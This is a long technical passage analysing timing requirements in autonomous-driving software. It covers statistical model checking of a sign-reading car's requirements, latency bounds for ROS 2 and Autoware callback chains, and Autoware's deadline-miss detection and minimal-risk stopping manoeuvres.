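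Queries of this kind cannot directly express that two events always coincide. For the periodic requirements, Kang and colleagues therefore add an observer, an automaton that runs alongside the car and enters a state called `fail` at the first mismatch. For R2, the observer checks only that each sign recognition starts at the same time as a camera trigger. A car that never started recognition would pass this check, so the 200 ms period needs separate evidence. Kang and colleagues used another type of query to measure the interval, which was 200 ms.

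### What the simulations reported

According to Kang and colleagues, every property passed a statistical test, at 95% confidence, of whether it holds with a probability of at least 0.95. Their results table lists such a test for only 23 of the 31 requirements. For R19, the 430 ms limit on the whole pipeline, the table lists a probability estimate and a set of simulations instead.

They also measured durations. The tool recorded the longest value in each of 100 or 500 runs and averaged these maxima.

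| Duration | Permitted | Average maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 20–30 ms | 29.8 ms |
| SignRecognition | 100–150 ms | 147.2 ms |
| Spread of Controller's five inputs (R13) | up to 40 ms | 30.6 ms |
| Controller and VehicleDynamic together (R17) | 150–250 ms | 229.7 ms |

The 229.7 ms for R17 is an average over 500 runs, so about half the runs can be expected to take longer. The average is about 20 ms below the 250 ms limit, but Kang and colleagues also report that 90% of the values lie between 207 and 249 ms, so some runs came close to the limit.

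The reported average maximum for R9 is 667 ms, with an uncertainty of 79 ms. This is the wrong statistic for checking a minimum gap, because a violation would show up in the shortest gap, which UPPAAL-SMC can also measure.

Some of the averages follow almost directly from the permitted ranges. A run of 3,000 ms contains about 15 sign recognitions. If each takes a random time between 100 and 150 ms, with all values equally likely, the longest in a run averages 146.9 ms, close to the reported 147.2 ms. The same calculation for 60 camera images gives 29.8 ms, as reported. This suggests that the model draws each stage's time from the range the requirement permits. If so, the checks of R5 and R6 could hardly fail, and they provide no evidence about how long real recognition software takes.

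The surroundings are artificial too. The type of traffic sign changes at random every 4 to 8 ms, which at 50 km/h means a new sign every 6 to 11 cm of road.

A few requirements were almost impossible to violate in these runs. R23, for example, requires the car to stop within 3,000 ms of recognising a stop sign. Its formula is violated only if a copy of the recognition event, delayed by 3,000 ms, ticks before the car has stopped. The car needs at least 120 ms to recognise its first sign, so the copy cannot tick before 3,120 ms. The run has ended by then, so R23 passes whether or not the car stops.

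The queries for R24 and R26 apply only when every stage involved has taken its worst-case time, and they count as satisfied otherwise. The maximum times averaged 146.7 ms for Controller and 96.6 ms for VehicleDynamic, against limits of 150 and 100 ms. If those limits are the worst-case times, a typical run never met the condition for the queries to apply.

One check, for deadlock (a state from which the model cannot continue), did not finish. It requires an exhaustive search that stores every state visited, and the tool ran out of memory. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the automaton that ticks every millisecond. The missing result matters for rules such as R27, because a model that gets stuck in one mode would pass simply by never entering two at once.

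### What 36 runs can show

Every probability estimate in the table is the same interval, 0.902 to 1. Kang and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but it can be inferred from the interval.

If a run satisfies a requirement with probability *q*, the chance that *n* runs in a row all satisfy it is *q*ⁿ. A standard method for 95% intervals sets the lower end at the value of *q* that makes this chance 2.5%, which is 0.025^(1/n). This gives 0.9000 for 35 runs, 0.9026 for 36 and 0.9051 for 37, so only 36 runs without a failure fit the published figure.

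These 36 runs add up to 108 seconds of simulated driving. They are compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10% of runs, so they do not show on their own that the 0.95 threshold is met. Showing that would take 72 runs without a failure. The separate statistical tests may well have used more runs, but the table lists none for R19.

With runs of three seconds, the 5% allowance would let a car accelerate while braking about once a minute and still satisfy R28.

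For comparison, a typical target for dangerous random faults in the most safety-critical car electronics is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If faults occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour, *T* must be long enough that this chance is 5% or less at that rate. This requires λT to be about 3, so *T* must be about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years, or ten billion times the 108 seconds of simulated driving behind each estimate. By the same calculation, 108 seconds without a violation would show only that the rate is below about 100 violations per hour.

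More computing time narrows the gap but cannot close it. Testing R9 alone took three hours, and Kang and colleagues call the process rather expensive. Simulation at this scale is better suited to finding common design errors. In their earlier study of the small robot car, Kang and colleagues found one such error, in which the left wheels stopped while the right wheels kept turning if the robot detected a stop sign during a left turn.

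### A surplus of obstacles

More runs would not help where a formula allows behavior that the English sentence forbids. R9 has this problem even with the 500 ms delay restored, because precedence compares only the number of events.

The car looks for obstacles every 40 ms. Suppose it detects one obstacle three times, at 0, 40 and 80 ms, and each detection counts as an event. The delayed copies tick at 500, 540 and 580 ms.

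| Time | What happens | Delayed obstacle events so far | Returns to running so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 ms | The last of the three delays runs out | 3 | 0 |
| 700 ms | The car resumes automatic running | 3 | 1 |
| 2,000 ms | A new obstacle forces an emergency stop | 3 | 1 |
| 2,010 ms | The car resumes automatic running | 3 | 2 |

The second return comes 10 ms after the obstacle but does not violate R9, because the first obstacle left a surplus of delayed events, each of which allows one early return. R17 does not have this weakness, because its two queries set upper and lower limits on the counts. An extra speed change would satisfy the upper limit for a later sign, but it would immediately break the lower one.

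If the obstacle event occurred only on entry into emergency stop, each stop would have one event and the formula would catch the second return. Kang and colleagues define the event as the vehicle detecting an obstacle, which suggests the first reading.

A safer version of the rule refers to the car's current mode and to the time since its latest stop:

```
Pr[<=3000]([] (run && stopped) imply x > 500) >= 0.95
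```

The variable `run` is true while the car runs automatically, and `stopped` becomes true at the first emergency stop. The stopwatch `x` restarts whenever the car enters emergency stop. The formula requires that whenever the car is running automatically after an emergency stop, the latest stop began more than 500 ms ago. At 2,010 ms in the example, `x` is 10, which violates this requirement. A designer who wants the road to be clear for 500 ms can also restart `x` at every detection during the stop. The same pattern covers R10 to R12, with the other modes in place of `run`.

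### Modes that overlap unnoticed

The exclusion rules compare flags that stay at 1 for at most a millisecond. Suppose the car enters left-turn mode at 1,000 ms and, while still in that mode, enters right-turn mode at 1,005 ms. If each event marks only the entry, the left flag returns to 0 by 1,001 ms, before the right flag becomes 1. The two modes can then overlap for seconds without violating R27.

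Whether this can happen depends on what the events mark, and the published definitions are inconsistent. One event means that the vehicle *is turning* left, and the other that right-turn mode *is activated*. If the left-turn event occurs in every millisecond of a left turn, the check catches a right turn that begins during a left turn, but not a left turn that begins during a right turn. Kang and colleagues model both events with the same tick automaton, so a mode must resend its signal every millisecond to remain visible. Their written description of the controller does not mention this.

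The remedy is again to use variables that stay true from entry to exit:

```
Pr[<=3000]([] !(inLeft && inRight)) >= 0.95
```

This means that, with a probability of at least 0.95, the two modes are never active at the same time during a run. Ordinary UPPAAL, which searches exhaustively, can check the stronger claim that the modes never overlap in any possible run, written `A[] !(inLeft && inRight)`. The stronger claim is more appropriate for a rule of this kind, provided the model is small enough to search.

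R18's formula also conflicts with R1 and R2. R18 allows 120 to 180 ms from camera trigger to sign type, and its formula pairs the nth trigger with the nth sign type. But the camera triggers every 50 ms, whereas sign recognition starts only every 200 ms. By the end of the first second, the 180 ms limit has passed for about 16 triggers, while recognition has produced at most five sign types. The formula must therefore fail in any run that satisfies R1 and R2, yet Kang and colleagues report all three requirements as valid. That result makes sense only if the tool counted some other event, such as the images sent to recognition.

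### The proof route

Kang and Huang modelled the same car in Simulink, a graphical tool for modelling dynamic systems, and checked the model with an add-on called Simulink Design Verifier. The add-on translates the model and a property into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an execution that violates the property. If the solver finds one, the add-on produces a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If the solver shows that none exists, the property is proved for the model.

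Proofs usually concern rules that must always hold, but Kang and Huang kept the 0.95 threshold. Next to the car model they placed a chart with two counters, one for all relevant ticks and one for those that satisfy the rule. When the first counter reaches a chosen sample size, the chart enters a `fail` state if the second is below 95% of that size. The tool then had to prove that the chart never enters `fail` within 60,000 steps, or one minute of driving, and it did so for all the requirements.

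Kang and Huang thus proved that at least 95% of the ticks are correct. For the exclusion rules, they count the steps in which at least one of the two events occurs. If one of two modes is always active, and each mode's event occurs in every millisecond that mode is active, the modes may overlap for three seconds in a minute.

The proof also covers only the surroundings in the model. Kang and Huang generate signs and obstacles with a pseudo-random number generator, in which each of six sign types is equally likely and obstacles have a probability of at most 5%. If the generator starts from a fixed seed, it always produces the same sequence, so the proof would cover only one minute of one particular drive. A proof with freely chosen inputs would cover every possible sequence of signs and obstacles.

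This method avoids some of the problems of the simulations. A minute is long enough to test the 3,000 ms limit in R23, the model for R9 includes the 500 ms delay, and the check of R2 includes the 200 ms period. However, the method still compares counts for R9, so the example with the three detections passes here too.

The exclusion rules took the most time and memory to prove, at roughly four to eight hours each and up to 23 GB. They are probably true by design in this model. The controller is in either an emergency state or a normal state, and turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking are separate substates of the normal state. Only one substate is usually active at a time in such a state machine. The model also has no separate programs that could hold conflicting records of the mode.

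Matching results from two tools are not independent confirmation if the tools share their formulas, including the mismatched limit for R22. Kang and Huang have put their Simulink models in a public GitHub library, so other researchers can rerun the proofs or correct the formulas.

### The 20-second rule

The same group used both tools on a reversion limit 40 times as long. *Formal Analysis of Non-functional Properties for a Cooperative Automotive System* (Kang, Huang and Mu, 2018) describes three vehicles that drive in a line and exchange positions and speeds by radio. If messages fail to arrive, a vehicle switches from automatic to manual mode. The driver should then wait at least 20 seconds before switching back (R30 to R32 in that paper's numbering).

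The rule is longer than R9 but has a similar gap, because it does not require the radio link to be working again when the 20 seconds end. It is also written for the driver, so a designer would have to add that the software ignores the switch during those 20 seconds.

The check used 2 seconds instead of the required 20. The logical formula contains the number 2,000, which is in milliseconds, since other formulas in the list write 500 ms as 500. The description of the UPPAAL-SMC check also has the driver in control for at least 2 seconds. The simulated runs last only 3 seconds, which is too short to test a 20-second rule anyway. In the UPPAAL-SMC model, a vehicle switches to manual mode after 2 seconds without a message, so a forbidden return from manual mode can appear only in the last second of a run.

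The formula also requires something that the sentence does not. Its "until" operator requires automatic mode to stay off until it comes on again, at step 2,000 or later. Kang and colleagues define "until" so that the second event, here the return to automatic mode, must eventually happen. A vehicle that stayed in manual mode for the rest of the journey would therefore violate the rule, even though the rule is meant to keep it in manual mode for a while.

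Both tools accepted R30 to R32 but found a fault elsewhere in the model. After a left turn, the vehicles can end up in different lanes because each turns at a different point. In one simulated run, the first follower turned at position 184 and the second at 157. The paper's text accordingly describes the two requirements on left turns as invalid in both tools, but its results table lists them as valid.

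The corrected form of R9 also works for the 20-second rule, with `auto` for automatic mode, `failed` for an earlier switch to manual mode because of lost messages, and a stopwatch `y` that restarts at each such switch:

```
Pr[<=60000]([] (auto && failed) imply y > 20000) >= 0.95
```

Runs of 60 seconds are long enough to include the message failure, the full 20 seconds and a later return to automatic mode. The formula does not require the vehicle to return to automatic mode.

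## Autoware: bounding the delay from sensor to actuator

The sign-reading car has four parts that run one after another. Autoware, the open-source stack that took half a second to get from sensor data to a driving decision on He and Shi's car, has many more parts, which run in parallel at different rates. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Design Space Exploration in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shih, Wang and colleagues (2025) count about 80 connected programs in a typical driving task with one version, Autoware.Auto. Automated valet parking still needs about 30.

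### A graph of callbacks

Autoware runs on ROS 2, the Robot Operating System, a software layer on top of an operating system such as Linux. Its programs, called nodes, exchange messages through named channels called topics. The unit of work is the *callback*, a function that ROS 2 runs in response to an event. A timer callback runs at a fixed period, and a subscription callback runs when a message arrives. A third type runs once matching messages have arrived from several topics.

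Yano and Azumi describe a representative configuration in which sensor data flows into two parallel branches. The localization branch has a 20 ms deadline and works out the car's position by matching lidar scans to a map and combining the result with motion data. The perception branch runs on a 100 ms timer and detects and tracks objects, partly on a graphics processor (GPU). Both branches feed into planning, and control then turns the plan into commands on a 30 ms timer.

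Some messages trigger the next callback as soon as they arrive. Others wait in a queue or buffer until a callback with its own timer reads them, which makes the total delay hard to bound.

### From deadlines to a bound on the chain

A callback's deadline doesn't cover the time that its output spends waiting for the next callback to start.

Suppose perception and control always meet deadlines equal to their periods, 100 and 30 ms, and planning takes no time. The two deadlines add up to 130 ms. If a pedestrian steps out just after perception has read its input, the next run of perception, 100 ms later, is the first to include the pedestrian. It finishes at 200 ms, just after control has read its input. Control starts again at 230 ms and finishes at 260 ms, so the reaction takes twice the sum of the deadlines even though every callback has met its deadline.

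The same reasoning gives a general bound for a *cause-effect chain*, a sequence of tasks in which each reads the output of the one before. Let task *i* have period *Tᵢ* and worst-case response time *Rᵢ*. If new data becomes available at some moment, the task's next release comes at most *Tᵢ* later, and that run finishes at most *Rᵢ* after its release. The task's output therefore reflects the new data after *Tᵢ + Rᵢ* at the latest. The next task faces the same situation, so the delays add up:

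L ≤ (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (Teper, Bell and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound for ROS 2 and traces it to a 2007 paper by Davare and colleagues. The bound requires every task to run in every period and to read the newest available data. If a task starts as soon as its predecessor finishes, the sum includes only its response time, not its period.

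The bound is safe but often too high, because it assumes the longest possible wait at every step. In the invented example with a 50 ms camera and a 40 ms control timer, it gives 50 + 45 + 40 + 10 + 20 = 165 ms, including the 20 ms for the brakes. The actual maximum is 160 ms if recognition always takes 45 ms, because with those two periods a finished result never waits more than 35 ms for control.

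### What the executor does to the bound

The formula requires a worst-case response time for each callback, which depends on the *executor*, the part of ROS 2 that selects which callback runs next. The default executor collects all callbacks that are ready, runs each once to completion, and only then checks for new ones. A callback that becomes ready just after a check must wait for the whole round to finish, even if it is more urgent than every callback in that round. If a timer expires twice during a round, its callback runs only once.

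A skipped run invalidates the bound, because the data may then wait two periods instead of one. Runs are often skipped on a busy processor. Teper and colleagues ran seven simulated sensor tasks on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, for five minutes per configuration. The default executor repeatedly skipped runs, and so did the *events executor*, a newer alternative that ROS 2 has included since 2023. In some cases, 10% of the runs were skipped.

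Teper and colleagues then modified the events executor to choose the most urgent waiting callback each time one finishes. With this change, a standard formula gives the worst-case response time of callback *k* as the smallest *t* for which

t ≥ Cₖ + B + Σ ⌈t/Tᵢ⌉ · Cᵢ

Here *C* is a worst-case execution time, *B* is the longest execution time of any less urgent callback, and the sum covers all more urgent callbacks. *B* is needed because a ROS 2 callback cannot interrupt another, so even the most urgent callback must wait if a long one has just started.

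In the heaviest test, a motion sensor's callback needed 1 ms every 30 ms, and camera callbacks needed 16 ms each. Each callback also had 0.84 ms of scheduling overhead. The motion sensor had the highest priority, so no higher-priority callbacks added to its delay. Its worst-case response time was its own callback plus one camera callback, or 1.84 + 16.84 = 18.68 ms. For the cameras, the formula gave 83.66 ms, only a third of a millisecond below their 84 ms period. The modified executor skipped no runs, and the measured response times stayed within the calculated limits.

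Upgrading ROS 2 can invalidate such an analysis. Casini and colleagues report that timers were exempt from the round-based procedure in early releases but not in later ones, and that a recent release began to change the order within a round. Adding processor threads may not help, because by default all callbacks of a node belong to one group whose members never run in parallel.

### Why one maximum serves for reaction time and data age

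A chain needs a limit on reaction time so that the car responds soon enough, and a limit on data age so that it doesn't act on outdated information. Günzel, Teper and colleagues (2023), in *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age*, prove that a single calculation covers both.

In their proof, they take two consecutive runs of any task in the chain. They trace the earlier run's data back to the sensor reading it came from, and the later run's data forward to the first output that depends on it. The length of this path is the time from that reading to that output.

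If the chosen task is the first in the chain, the longest path is the maximum reaction time, because the reaction takes longest when an event occurs just after the earlier run has read the sensor. If the chosen task is the last, the longest path is the maximum data age, because the earlier run's output stays in use until the later run replaces it. Günzel and colleagues show that changing the chosen task from one to the next never changes the length of the longest path, so the two maxima are equal.

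The proof holds for any periods, priorities and number of processors. It requires each task's runs to read their inputs in order and write their outputs in order, and it does not cover the start-up phase before data has passed through the whole chain. ROS 2 can break the ordering requirement if a developer allows several runs of one callback to execute in parallel. A run that handles a simple scene can then finish before an earlier run that is still processing a crowded scene, and the older result later overwrites the newer one.

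The result also depends on the definition of data age. Some researchers measure it only until the last task writes its output, not until the next output replaces it. For periodic tasks, the maximum data age is then always shorter than the maximum reaction time. If control runs exactly every 30 ms and comes last in the chain, the difference is 30 ms.

Because a chain's maximum reaction time equals its maximum data age, a specification that allows 300 ms for reaction time but only 200 ms for data age in effect limits both to 200 ms. Typical values of the two can still differ.

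### How finishing sooner can lengthen the delay

Simulating a system with every task taking its worst-case execution time can miss the longest delay. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* gives a small example. The version below sets one of the paper's time units to 10 ms and adds names for the tasks.

Three tasks share one processor. A sensor task runs every 20 ms and takes up to 10 ms. It has the highest priority and can interrupt the others. A logging task, unrelated to driving, runs every 60 ms and takes between 5 and 25 ms. A control task also runs every 60 ms, takes 5 ms and has the lowest priority. The chain leads from the sensor task to the control task, and the two cases below differ only in how long the first run of the logging task takes.

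| | First logging run takes 25 ms | First logging run takes 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| First control run | 55–60 ms | 15–20 ms |
| Sensor reading it uses | taken at 40 ms | taken at 0 ms |
| Event with the longest wait | just after 40 ms | just after 0 ms |
| Sensor task reads the event | at 60 ms | at 20 ms |
| Next control run ends | at 120 ms | at 120 ms |
| Reaction time | 80 ms | 120 ms |

When logging finishes early, control also runs early and misses the sensor readings taken at 20 and 40 ms. An event just after 0 ms then has to wait for the next control run, which ends at 120 ms because logging takes its full 25 ms in the second cycle. A simulation with only worst-case execution times would give a maximum delay of 80 ms, which is 40 ms too low. The sum of periods and response times, (20 + 10) + (60 + 60) = 150 ms, is higher than the delay in either case.

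Programmers can remove such anomalies by fixing the times at which tasks exchange data. Under *logical execution time*, a task always reads its input at its release and publishes its output at its deadline, even if it finishes earlier. With deadlines equal to the periods, the longest reaction in the example is 140 ms however long the tasks take, compared with 120 ms in the anomaly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency*, reduce this delay by calculating later reading times and earlier publishing times that every task can still meet.

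The 2026 paper with the counterexample instead fixes which run of one task supplies data to which run of the next. It takes these pairs from a simulation that uses worst-case execution times. Each reader then waits for its assigned writer, and several past outputs stay in memory so that the right one is available. In the example, control would wait for the reading taken at 40 ms even when the processor is free at 15 ms, and the maximum would return to 80 ms. In the paper's experiments, the method shortened the maximum reaction time by 9 to 12% on average.

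### The sign-reading car takes up to 630 ms

The same reasoning explains why the sign-reading car can take 630 ms to react, although its pipeline has a limit of 430 ms. Recognition uses only one camera image in four, so for the bound, the chain begins with a task whose period is 200 ms. Adding that period to the 430 ms for the four stages gives 630 ms.

Günzel and colleagues' result implies that the maximum data age is also 630 ms. An image taken at 0 ms may affect the car's motion from 430 ms onwards. The next image used, taken at 200 ms, may not take effect until 630 ms, and the car acts on the first one until then.

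If a safety analysis called for a reaction within 430 ms, faster software would not be enough. The requirements set a minimum of 270 ms for the four stages, and the wait for an image can add 200 ms, so even the fastest permitted car can take up to 470 ms to react. Using every image would cut the longest wait to 50 ms and the worst reaction time to 480 ms. But recognition takes 100 to 150 ms per image, so the car would need to run three copies of it in parallel. An image that the software loses or cannot read adds another 200 ms.

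### Measured delays and where they end

Researchers often compare executors on the Autoware reference system, a benchmark that imitates Autoware's graph of callbacks with artificial workloads. They usually measure the delay along its "hot path", which runs from the lidar sensors to a program that estimates collisions. New data arrives ten times a second, and each set should get through before the next arrives, which implies a deadline of 100 ms.

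In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor*, Bell, Teper and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark for ten minutes per executor on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4. The delay stayed within 100 ms with every executor. With modified versions of the events executor, which run the most urgent callback first, it stayed below 25 ms, 63% less than with the default executor. In an earlier test by Teper and colleagues on two cores, the default executor took 2.6 times as long as their modified one.

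These results show how much scheduling matters, but they are not worst-case bounds. Bell and colleagues report the 99.7th percentile to exclude rare outliers, which they attribute to the operating system. A car would experience these outliers too. Ten minutes at ten passes a second is 6,000 passes, so the figures could omit up to 18 slower ones.

The choice of end point matters just as much. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) followed messages through the same reference system to the simulated vehicle interface. The delay was 370 ms for the first message and 571 ms for the third. Giving one program a second thread cut the first message's delay to 298 ms. The hardware and set-up differed from those of Bell and colleagues, but much of the difference in delay probably comes from the longer path, which includes planning and control.

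Such measurements require tracing tools. The basic one, ros2_tracing, records when a callback starts and ends and when it publishes a message. It is hard to tell which input produced which output, because a ROS 2 program publishes messages without specifying their recipients, and a callback may store data that another one uses later. Autoware_Perf and CARET ("chain-aware ROS 2 evaluation tool") use such records to measure the delay along a chosen path. According to Yano and Azumi, another tool, TILDE, also tracks the age of the data behind each message and detects missed deadlines while the system runs. That makes it useful in a moving car, where a missed deadline may have to trigger a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

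Tracing the delay on He and Shi's car showed that message passing took 369 of the 522 ms. They replaced it with memory shared by the sender and receiver. The sender fills one of two buffers while the receiver reads the other, and then switches them, so the receiver always gets the newest complete data. The average delay to a driving decision fell to 290 ms, which shortens the stopping distance by 4.1 m at 64 km/h.

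With the new method, the car matched 9.5 lidar scans per second to its map, up from 7.5. Its lidar delivers ten scans a second, so about a quarter of them went unused before the change. The new method also skips data when the receiver is slow, which He and Shi consider safer than working through a backlog of old readings.

### Why one worst-case figure fails, and what a probability adds

All these bounds depend on worst-case execution times, which are hard to obtain for perception software because its speed varies with the scene and with the other programs running. Most timing models also cover only the main processor. If two neural networks need the GPU at the same time, a bound that leaves out the GPU may be too low.

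Even without a GPU, shared memory can make the calculated maximum delay too high. Processor cores often share a cache, a small fast memory, and one core can push another's data out of it. Without information about when the programs run, an analysis has to leave out any benefit from the shared cache. Zhu, Gao and colleagues used the schedule to rule out conflicts that cannot happen (*Reducing End-to-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains with Shared Cache Analysis*, 2026). This lowered the calculated maximum delay by up to 34% on two cores and 26% on four. Their method assumes a single chain on each core, or chains with equal periods that can be merged into one. Autoware's graph is much more complex.

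A probabilistic bound gives a time and the probability of exceeding it, rather than an absolute limit. *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* (2023) calculates such bounds for whole chains, accounting for random response times and task failures. An engineer can then choose the probability to match the safety goal. It has to be very small because a car runs the chain so often. At ten passes a second, a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit on each pass means, on average, one violation in about 28 hours of driving.

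Averaging over different scenes can make such a figure misleading. Suppose recognition takes 40 ms plus 0.5 ms for each object, and its limit is 80 ms. If 1% of scenes contain 100 objects and the rest contain fewer than 50, the probability of exceeding the limit is 1%. At a crowded crossing with 100 objects, however, recognition takes 90 ms and misses its limit every time, so the misses are concentrated where there are the most pedestrians.

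Yano and Azumi therefore propose modeling the two sources of variation separately. The model would use the number of objects or laser points to calculate the variation that depends on the scene, and use probabilities only for the remaining variation from the hardware and other programs. In the example, the car could then slow down whenever the number of objects approached 80. No existing analysis does this for a complete driving system, and they list it as an open problem.

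### When one network replaces the chain

Some driving models of 2025 and 2026 replace most of the chain with one neural network, which takes in camera images and produces a trajectory, the path and speed for the next few seconds. Recognition, tracking and planning are then no longer separate programs, so the time limits for each of them disappear, along with the limits on how far apart their intermediate results may arrive. This also removes much of the message passing that slowed He and Shi's car.

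The limit on the time between the pedestrian's first step and the car's braking still applies, because it follows from speed and distance. The total delay must stay below this limit, and it still includes the wait for an image and the delays from the camera, the network, the control program and the brakes.

The network counts twice in this sum if it handles one decision at a time and starts the next when the last is finished. Its period then equals its run time, and an image that arrives just after a start has to wait for a full run before its own begins. The SWIFT paper's times per decision show what this means at 50 km/h:

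| Model | Time per decision | Longest wait plus run | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 110 ms | 220 ms | 3.1 m |
| Fastest of the stronger video-prediction models | 340 ms | 680 ms | 9.4 m |
| Slowest of them | 790 ms | 1,580 ms | 21.9 m |

The last distance is longer than the 13.8 m the car needs for hard braking. SWIFT's figure comes from a simulated driving benchmark, and a computer in a car may be slower. On the miniature car, the network took only 2.5 of 59.5 ms, so a faster one would have made almost no difference.

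A single network can make timing more predictable. If it performs the same calculations for every image, a crowded crossing takes no longer to process than an empty road, although other programs may still compete for the GPU. A model that writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory loses this advantage, because longer text takes more time. A single network also makes the cause of a delay harder to find, since a tool that traces callbacks records only one long run.

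An internal limit on the age of the data used to compute the trajectory becomes more important. A trajectory covers several seconds, so when the network is late, a control program on a 30 ms timer can keep sending commands from the old one. Control then meets all its deadlines while the images its commands are based on get older. Engineers need a separate age limit to catch this. A model like SWIFT needs one for each input, because it combines current images with a scene summary that can be almost two seconds old.

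## Autoware: switching to a minimal-risk manoeuvre when a deadline is missed

Execution times vary with the traffic scene and processor load, so Autoware's developers do not expect every run of the software to finish on time. In *Deadline Miss Early Detection Method for DAG Tasks Considering Variable Execution Time*, Toba and Azumi (2024) consider it impossible to rule out missed deadlines. Autoware therefore has a fallback, a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM) that stops the car. An early design note by TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, contains two requirements for this fallback: the system shall detect deadline misses, and it can trigger an action after detecting one.

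### From a missed deadline to a stop

In TIER IV's design, the first program in a chain writes its release time into its message, and the later programs pass that time on unchanged. A monitor adds the chain's period to this time to get the next run's release time, then adds the deadline. If the period is 100 ms, the deadline is 300 ms and the latest message carries a release time of 1,000 ms, the next run starts at 1,100 ms and its output must arrive by 1,400 ms. If the output is late, the monitor reports a miss. It does not have to wait for the late message, so it also detects when a program has crashed.

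The deadline stays the same at every speed. TIER IV assumes that developers set it short enough for all the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, so a slow car may start a minimal-risk manoeuvre because of a delay it could have tolerated.

A simpler program, Autoware's *topic_state_monitor*, checks ten times a second whether messages on a topic are still arriving. By default, it reports an error if no message arrives for more than one second, and a warning if the rate drops below one message every two seconds. Perception normally delivers ten results a second, but with these defaults it could slow to one every 0.9 seconds without triggering a warning. A car at 50 km/h travels 12.5 m in that time, so developers need to set stricter limits for important topics.

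An error then affects which modes the car may use. Autoware's *Operation mode* page lists four: stop, autonomous, local (for example, someone nearby drives with a joystick) and remote. Autonomous mode is available only while the diagnostics for the map, localization, planning, perception, control, the vehicle and the system are all in order. If autonomous mode becomes unavailable during automated driving, a program called the MRM handler selects a way to stop.

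Autoware's *Fail-safe* page describes three minimal-risk manoeuvres. An emergency stop brakes as hard as possible, a comfortable stop brakes more gently, and a pull-over moves the car to the side of the road before stopping. The car can change from a comfortable stop or a pull-over to an emergency stop, but not back. The standard configuration does not use the pull-over.

The handler runs ten times a second. According to Autoware's *mrm_handler* page, it also triggers an emergency stop if it receives no information about the available modes for more than 0.5 seconds, which covers a failure of the diagnostic system itself. The program that performs the stop has 10 ms to respond to the handler's request.

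Finally, a gate in front of the vehicle interface switches from forwarding the normal planner's commands to forwarding the MRM's. The emergency stop begins from the last normal control command. This avoids a sudden jump in steering or braking, but that command may already be out of date. A newer version of the gate also checks every command source for time-outs and sends a built-in stop command if the selected source fails.

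### How long the sequence may take

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road-vehicle electronics, sets a time budget for such a sequence. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. The car has to detect the fault and react within it:

fault detection time + fault reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

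The reaction ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state or begins emergency operation, a temporary mode on the way to a safe state. If engineers treat the MRM as emergency operation, the car must start the manoeuvre within the interval but can stop later.

The length of the interval depends on the hazard. For steering, *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020), an article from the supplier JTEKT, starts from two safety goals. A steering failure must not take the car out of its lane, and neither must an unnecessary steering movement.

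In this example, the time-outs and update rates are Autoware's defaults unless marked otherwise, and the other numbers are assumptions. A car is travelling at 50 km/h when perception fails, just after reporting 30 m of clear road. The car needs 13.8 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so it can travel another 16.2 m before it has to brake. That takes 1,170 ms, which is the fault-tolerant time interval if the hazardous event is the moment when braking can no longer prevent a collision.

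| Step | Longest time with default time-out | Longest time with 300 ms time-out (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the time-out for missing data expires | 1,000 ms | 300 ms |
| Detection: the monitor makes its next check | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Detection: autonomous mode becomes unavailable (assumed) | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Reaction: the MRM handler runs again | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Reaction: the stop program answers | 10 ms | 10 ms |
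| Reaction: the brakes respond (assumed) | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,410 ms | 710 ms |

With the default time-out, the car brakes 240 ms too late and hits an object 30 m away at about 25 km/h. The shorter time-out leaves 460 ms to spare.

The type of stop also matters. A comfortable stop from 50 km/h, assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s², takes 48 m, so it would end in a collision even if the car detected the fault immediately. The MRM handler chooses the type of stop based on which parts of the system have failed. Its listed inputs don't include the distance to the nearest obstacle, which would be out of date after a perception failure anyway.

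### Warning before the deadline

If a monitor waits for the deadline to pass, the car loses time it could have used to react. Toba and Azumi's method looks for delays earlier in the chain. For every run of every program, it calculates the latest start time that leaves enough time for the rest of the chain. If the program starts later than that, the car can begin the MRM before the deadline has passed.

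An earlier version of the method assumed that every program takes its worst-case execution time. Programs rarely take that long, so most of its warnings could be false. Toba and Azumi instead use a probability distribution for each program's execution time. In one of their examples, the last program in the chain must finish by 100 ms. It takes 15 ms in 72% of runs, 20 ms in 18%, 25 ms in 8% and 30 ms in 2%.

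| Latest start | Probability of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|
| 70 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 98% |
| 80 ms | 90% |
| 85 ms | 72% |

The developer chooses the lowest acceptable probability of finishing in time. With a threshold of 100%, a start at 72 ms triggers a warning, although 98% of such runs would finish in time. With a threshold of 95%, only a start after 75 ms triggers a warning.

For programs earlier in the chain, the method combines the distributions by multiplying probabilities. If one program is slow in 20% of runs and the next in 10%, both are slow in 2%. This is correct only if the delays are independent. A crowded crossing may slow both programs at once. Both could then be slow in as many as 10% of runs, and the method would overestimate the chance of finishing in time.

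The calculation happens during development. For a system with 100 programs, about the size of Autoware, it took less than 40 seconds. The car only has to compare each start time with a stored limit.

Toba and Azumi tested the method in simulation, on random program graphs with execution times modelled on measurements of Autoware. They ran 500 graphs ten times each at every load level.

| Threshold | Average time gained by early detection |
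|---|---|
| 100% | 302 ms |
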